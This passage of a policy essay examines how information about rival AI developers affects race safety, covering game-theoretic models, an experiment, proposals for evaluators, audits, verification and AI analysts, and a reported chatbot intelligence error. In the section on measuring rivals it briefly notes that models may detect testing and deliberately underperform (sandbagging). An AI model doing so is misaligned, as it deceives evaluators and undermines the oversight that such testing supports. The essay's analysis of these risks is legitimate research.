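The result depends heavily on what a laggard does when it learns how far behind it is. A laggard just behind the leader may be able to win by taking a few more risks, but one far behind would have to take enormous risks for a small chance of winning, and may prefer to let the leader finish safely.

A laggard can also be more dangerous than an equal. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, modelled states that can delay using a technology until they understand it better. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating, and those far behind give up. The shared risk therefore falls as the laggard catches up if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, but rises if enmity is moderate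 or the laggard is weak.

Participants in a laboratory experiment did not clearly give up when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The analysis covered 338 people.

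The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. The evidence is weak because the effect of position was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

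The rival's last move mattered more. In a level race, a player who had just chosen safely had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to the unsafe option if the rival had just chosen it. This suggests that people respond to a rival's actions as well as its position. But all the players could see both, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding either would have led to safer choices.

### Ignorance is not the same as error

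Armstrong and Emery-Xu's models compare races in which states know their rivals' capabilities with races in which they don't. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is, so none of the players is misinformed. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race in which capabilities were private, but American officials were misinformed as well as short of information, because they feared they were behind when they were in fact ahead.

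Correcting a false belief can make a much larger difference than filling a gap in knowledge. Suppose that the leading team in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1, is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. It will choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If it knew its true lead, it would choose 0.8 and run a 20 per cent risk, so a critic who corrected the mistake would make everyone safer. If the team instead overestimated its lead, a critic who corrected it would give the team a reason to take less care. Without the correction, though, the team might lose to a rival that took hardly any care.

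### Knowing what a rival will do

In both models, the only uncertainty is about capability. Everyone knows that each team wants to win and how much it would mind losing. The government in the worked decision instead did not know whether its rival was sprinting. Learning that a rival is close behind can be alarming, but it may still be reassuring to find out that the rival is not trying to overtake.

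The models also treat the race as a single round in which each team chooses its safety level once. Teams cannot promise to be careful as long as the others are, so information cannot be used to check such a promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role if teams could make agreements.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can each speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is a risk whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it. The companies can restrain each other if each keeps pace with safety research for as long as the other does, and races if it sees the other go faster.

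That threat works less well if a company can hide its progress. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed a company could develop its models, and rivals see each new model six months late. A company that cheats can then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. Disclosing internal capabilities makes this race safer, and the economists mention embedded evaluators as one way to do this. The same disclosure could increase the danger in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, where a company that learned its rival was close could respond only by cutting corners.

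Even information about whether a rival has stopped can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company may face a "crazy" rival that will never stop. In one of their examples, each company thinks its rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If time is measured in years, racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year.

If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, two rational companies can still both stop at once, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops and they race until disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, a company can stop first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow. Improving transparency a little could therefore be worse than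 leaving it alone, though only at some levels of trust.

These results also depend on both companies knowing how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if the risk is low enough compared with the profits from racing, neither company will hold back for long, no matter how quickly it can see what the other is doing. Real companies disagree about the danger, and one that thinks the risk is low may keep racing even after learning that all its rivals have slowed down.

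## Proposals to test claims about AI rivals, and what stands in their way

Better information about a rival helps only if someone collects it and the people who decide how fast to move believe it. In AI, companies and governments mostly judge their rivals for themselves. Most outside evaluators test what a company's own model can do and how well its safeguards work, not whether the company is right about its competitors.

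Five arrangements, some of them only proposed, produce evidence about rivals or could be adapted to do so.

| Arrangement | Who would do the testing | What they would see | Whom they would tell | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment office for a national AGI project | Government analysts kept apart from the developers | Chinese data centres, chip supplies and researchers | Not specified | Plans for crises, and possibly a slower project |
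| Public measurement | Research institutes | Released models and visible computing power | Everyone | Nothing automatic |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers inside a company | Unreleased models | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms |
| Auditors under the White House accord | An outside auditor working with the company | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | The company fixes the problems |
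| Exchanges between governments | Officials and scientists of both countries | What each side agrees to show | Both governments | Possibly an agreement |

None of these proposals assigns anyone to argue against the accepted view of a rival, which is the job of Israel's devil's advocate office.

### An office separate from the developers

The first proposal comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers how the US government should run AGI development if it took the work over from private companies, but takes no position on whether it should. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to blame the project's lack of caution on bad estimates of German and Soviet progress. To avoid repeating this, she wants an office to track how close other countries, chiefly China, are to AGI. The office would be "strictly separate" from the teams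 building the American system, because developers who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate what China is doing.

She suggests placing the office in the Department of Defense and modelling it on the Office of Net Assessment, which projected long-term military trends. The new office's analysts could use electricity grid data to estimate how much power Chinese data centres consume. They could also study how well export controls work and how many chips smugglers bring into China, and keep lists of the most important Chinese companies and researchers. The office would also write detailed plans for crises, including one in which China was about to achieve AGI.

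Keeping the office separate from the developers removes one conflict of interest, but the Pentagon has others. During the missile gap debate, the highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from a military service that wanted more missiles of its own. An office that plans for Chinese AGI would also seem more important whenever China seemed closer to building it. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say who would receive the office's findings. If only the project's leaders did, they could quietly ignore a report that the race was less close than they had claimed.

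Another part of her paper offers a partial remedy, a dissent channel for technical staff like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the objection. Objectors can appeal, and a surrogate can speak for those who wish to remain anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse intends the channel for worries about safety, but it would serve equally well for an analyst who thought the office was overrating China. Unlike most dissent channels, it also requires a decision, which the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes never got.

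The timing is a bigger weakness. The office would begin work only after the government had committed to building AGI, so its findings could come too late, as those of the Alsos mission did. But its duties don't require a national project, so a government could set up the office beforehand.

### Measuring rivals from outside

Some public estimates already exist, such as Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by about seven months. Critics can challenge it without a security clearance, which is a great advantage over a secret estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government pay for more such work by research centres, which have already studied the chip supply chain and how many Chinese science graduates stay in the United States.

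How much such measurements can reveal is disputed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The United States and China would deter each other from seeking control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, so each would have to know how close the other was. The commentary argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things to observe, may be unreliable signs of progress because a better algorithm or model design could help a rival advance without new infrastructure. Washington might miss a Chinese laboratory's discovery of a much better design, or it might attack because it mistook chips stockpiled for a Chinese national cloud service as evidence of a sprint to superintelligence.

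Visiting the data centre would not settle the matter either. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector at a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Software is also easy to lie about. A company that needs investors might exaggerate what its models can do, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to understate its progress, and according to the commentary, China will probably do so.

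A count of a rival's chips and electricity shows the most it could train by known methods, whatever its leaders claim, but new methods could still produce a surprise.

DeepSeek's R1 is the obvious test case, and the two works interpret it differently. The AI Frontiers commentary treats R1 as an example of how an advance in algorithms can escape notice, and quotes a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers professed surprise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a later analysis according to which a simple extrapolation of known trends would have predicted R1's performance. Both could be right. If the trend was visible beforehand, Washington had enough evidence but lacked someone to extrapolate from it and show officials the result, which a critic working from public data could have done. But the right trend is much easier to find after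 the event, so a fairer test of whether outsiders can predict such advances would be to publish forecasts of the next Chinese models before their release and score them afterwards.

Tests of released models can soon stop separating the leaders, because models improve quickly and begin to answer nearly every question correctly. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a few months after its predecessor had scored 2 per cent. When two models score 96 and 98 per cent on a test of 50 questions, they differ by one question, and nobody can convert that into a lag in months. Testers can write harder questions, and they can report a range instead of a single lag when a test has become too easy. Some models may also be able to tell when they are being tested and deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, which would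 make a rival look weaker than it is.

### Testers inside the companies

Public tests also miss models that a company keeps private, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months. The most direct remedy is embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026. With continuing access, they could see a strong model before its release and notice if a company had stopped training one.

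The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September also gives outsiders a role, but a narrower one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that the companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check these controls, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether they "are operating as intended". A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any faults.

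The government will not appoint a common auditor, and the accord does not prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on them, auditors could examine companies in such different ways that nobody could compare the results, even if the companies published them.

None of the four clauses concerns competitors. If a company relaxed a safeguard because it believed a rival was about to release a dangerous model, it would have to convince the auditor that its remaining controls worked, but not that the belief was true. This matters because some companies' safety policies make their precautions depend on such beliefs.

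A small change would let the auditor check these beliefs. Whenever a company relied on a claim about a rival, it could record the claim, the evidence for it and what would change its mind, and the auditor could read the record. Jervis long ago gave governments the same advice. The auditor could spot many bad arguments without knowing anything about the rival. For example, the record might show that a company had inferred a competitor's plans from its chip purchases, or had not revised a forecast after the competitor missed a date.

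### Could one evaluator compare the companies?

An evaluator with access to several companies could go further and check the claim directly, by running the same private tests on each company's best internal model to see which is ahead.

How much evaluators could establish would depend on how many companies let them in. Suppose three of five leading developers admit an evaluator. If one of the three says it is behind, the evaluator can confirm this by finding a stronger model at another. If one says it is well ahead, the evaluator can refute this by finding an equally strong model at another, but can't confirm it without access to all five, because the two closed companies might have something better. Chinese companies would be the hardest to include. So if a company's policy requires it to slow down only when it is clearly in the lead, partial access could show that it has no duty to slow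 down, but could not show that it has one.

Testing models also takes different skills from judging intentions. An evaluator might find that two companies have equally capable models without learning that one of them plans to wait three months before training its next one. Access to staff, budgets and training schedules would help evaluators learn a company's plans, but the company could still change them.

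If every company used the same evaluator, a flawed test that made one developer look six months ahead would mislead all its rivals at once, and they would have no second opinion to check it against. Using two evaluators who worked separately and then compared conclusions would reduce this risk, but each company would have to let in twice as many outsiders.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Companies have good reasons to refuse outside evaluation. An evaluator that works at three laboratories learns the secrets of all three, and could reveal one just by asking a pointed question. It could reduce this risk by answering only a narrow question, such as whether any company it has examined is within three months of the one asking. A yes or no would not reveal how a rival's model works, but it would reveal roughly where the rival stands, and in some races that knowledge makes a company less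 careful. The evaluator could instead tell only a regulator, but unless the regulator acted on the answer, the companies would go on guessing.

Competition law is a separate obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Supreme Court found that makers of cardboard boxes had broken the law by giving each other their recent prices, although they had not agreed what to charge. AI companies that exchanged training schedules would be sharing equally sensitive information, and a joint promise to train more slowly would look even more like an agreement to restrict output.

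Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to act together on their beliefs about their rivals than to test those beliefs. An outside body can collect confidential figures and publish only a range, so that no company learns another's plans. Under the accord, the companies already meet about safety standards, which is much easier to defend than meeting about release dates. For anything closer to a coordinated slowdown, the companies would be wise to ask Congress for an explicit exemption. Congress would then have to decide whether the leading companies wanted to limit competition for the public's benefit or their own.

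### Critics who need an invitation

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR, an independent research organisation, to evaluate their models. METR gets access it could not otherwise get, but each company can choose not to invite it back. Under the accord, the auditor also works with the company. Even without such a threat, an awkward critic can lose touch with what is going on, as the Israeli devil's advocates sometimes did.

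Dependent critics can still be useful, because a company that wants investors to believe its safety claims needs an evaluator with a reputation for honesty. But such an evaluator is freer to criticise a safeguard than to tell the company that its reason for hurrying is wrong.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more firmly established American body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must give them access to its facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it may reject the recommendations. She offers the board as a model for choosing experts to oversee an AGI project, and would give those experts binding powers. The board's weaker powers may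 be better for testing beliefs about rivals. A panel can be wrong about China, so it makes sense to let it force the government to answer its argument but not to adopt its conclusion.

Finding members would be difficult because most people who understand frontier models well enough work for the companies or used to, and many of the rest have taken public positions for or against slowing down. Choosing members from only one of these groups would repeat the mistake the Senate committee found in Team B.

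### Many developers and little time

Team B had a single estimate to criticise, whereas beliefs about AI rivals are scattered among companies, agencies and investors, and hardly any are written down. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites.

The number of laboratories being watched affects the risk of false alarms as well as the workload. Suppose a foreign government watches 12 laboratories, and each year it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is close to superintelligence. If the errors are independent, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Under a policy of sabotage, any false alarm could start a conflict. Watching only the few developers with enough chips to lead would reduce false alarms, but it would mean ignoring small teams with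 clever ideas, a concern raised in the *AI Frontiers* commentary.

Assessments also take time. Even a review as short as Team B's, which took twelve weeks, would use up over a third of a seven-month lead. The leading American companies are less than seven months apart, so a careful comparison of them might be out of date by the time it appeared. The commentary considers a more extreme case, in which an AI system improves itself within days or even minutes. No review could keep up with that, so only arrangements made beforehand would help.

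Governments can move information faster. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes a version of it for dangerous AI capabilities, reports that CRITIC cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But the system does not help officials judge the warnings they receive. Faster delivery would not have helped with the Israeli warnings of September 2023, for example, because they arrived in good time.

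A standing panel would save more time if it stated in advance what it expected to see, as the Hyland panel did with Soviet missile tests. A panel on Chinese AI could predict chip purchases, new data centres and the release dates of leading models. If someone in Washington then claimed that China had begun an AI sprint, the panel would only have to compare its predictions with what had happened.

### Exchanges between governments

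Governments could also show each other evidence directly. Hastings-Woodhouse wants crisis plans, including one for when the American project has paused because of a catastrophic risk. In that case, she advises the United States to tell China, ideally with proof of the capability that caused the alarm, and to start work on a treaty.

China would need some way to know that the pause was real. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a programme at a Department of Energy laboratory to develop verification methods, including controls built into AI chips. The work would be less secret than the AGI project, so foreign scientists could take part. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, while their governments were still competing in nuclear weapons. The tests were meant to help verify a treaty the two countries had signed in 1974, which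 shows how long such work can take. The chip controls are not ready yet. She cites one study's estimate that they will take several years and another's that about 18 months of concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes.

An invited inspection has an advantage over spying. The commentary in *AI Frontiers* points out that a spy sent to learn how close a rival is can also steal the means of catching up, so a country that discovers the spy will assume the worst. But inspectors see only what their hosts allow, and a suspicious government can dismiss the inspection as a show. Evidence deserves more weight if it is harder to fake. Leaving a large data centre idle for six months under foreign observation is expensive, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a speech, which anyone can make. The US–China dialogue of 2026 has so far produced statements that are similarly easy to make.

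### AI systems as analysts

AI systems might ease the shortage of time and expertise, since they can read far more than any panel and draft a case against the official view in minutes. It is less clear how well they judge opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously.

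Payne scored the moves on a scale that the models could not see. Major conventional operations counted as 80 points, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. In the games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Across all the games, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but its underestimates averaged 172 points.

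Some of the mistakes are familiar. Claude usually kept its word at low levels of violence and went further than it had announced at higher ones. GPT-5.2, which tended towards restraint, put this down to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that Claude might be doing it on purpose. Payne calls this error "projection", which is the same as mirror imaging. The models also trusted past behaviour too much. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline. On the eleventh turn of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, so Claude thought its resolve was weakening and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

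One of Payne's examples is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it looks. He describes two games in which Gemini forecast restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. In both, the simulation had randomly raised GPT-5.2's move to all-out war, as it occasionally did to represent accidents. In one game, Gemini had seriously misjudged GPT-5.2, expecting a conventional attack when GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign. In the other, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 seems to have chosen a final nuclear warning, so Gemini was nearly right about GPT-5.2's intention.

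The simulation shows that a language model can repeat the errors that a red team is supposed to catch. It provides little evidence about whether a model could estimate a Chinese laboratory's progress, because the opponents were other models in an invented crisis. Payne also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that is more relevant to using models as red teams. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models were significantly more aggressive than human experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

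Several AI analysts may also make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. If three human analysts each have a 20 per cent chance of missing something, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same model, the chance that all three miss it may stay near 20 per cent. An agency that used one model both to write an estimate and to criticise it would appear to have a second opinion, but not an independent one.

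The US military has already had a scare of this kind. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that in the spring, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which gives more of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the report. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called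 off the operation.

CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source called the report "entirely false", but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one source's opinion, though boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would still have been dangerous.

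Human analysts have made similar mistakes without AI, as when the CIA mistook Iraq's rocket tubes for centrifuge parts. Here, AI sped up the error and perhaps made it look more finished by the time others read it. Intelligence officials told CNN that they feel pressure to produce reports faster now that they have these tools, and that no single set of rules governs their use. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the material behind the report. A rule requiring analysts to mark where AI was used in every such report, and to attach the original evidence, would let the next reader do the same before aircraft take off.
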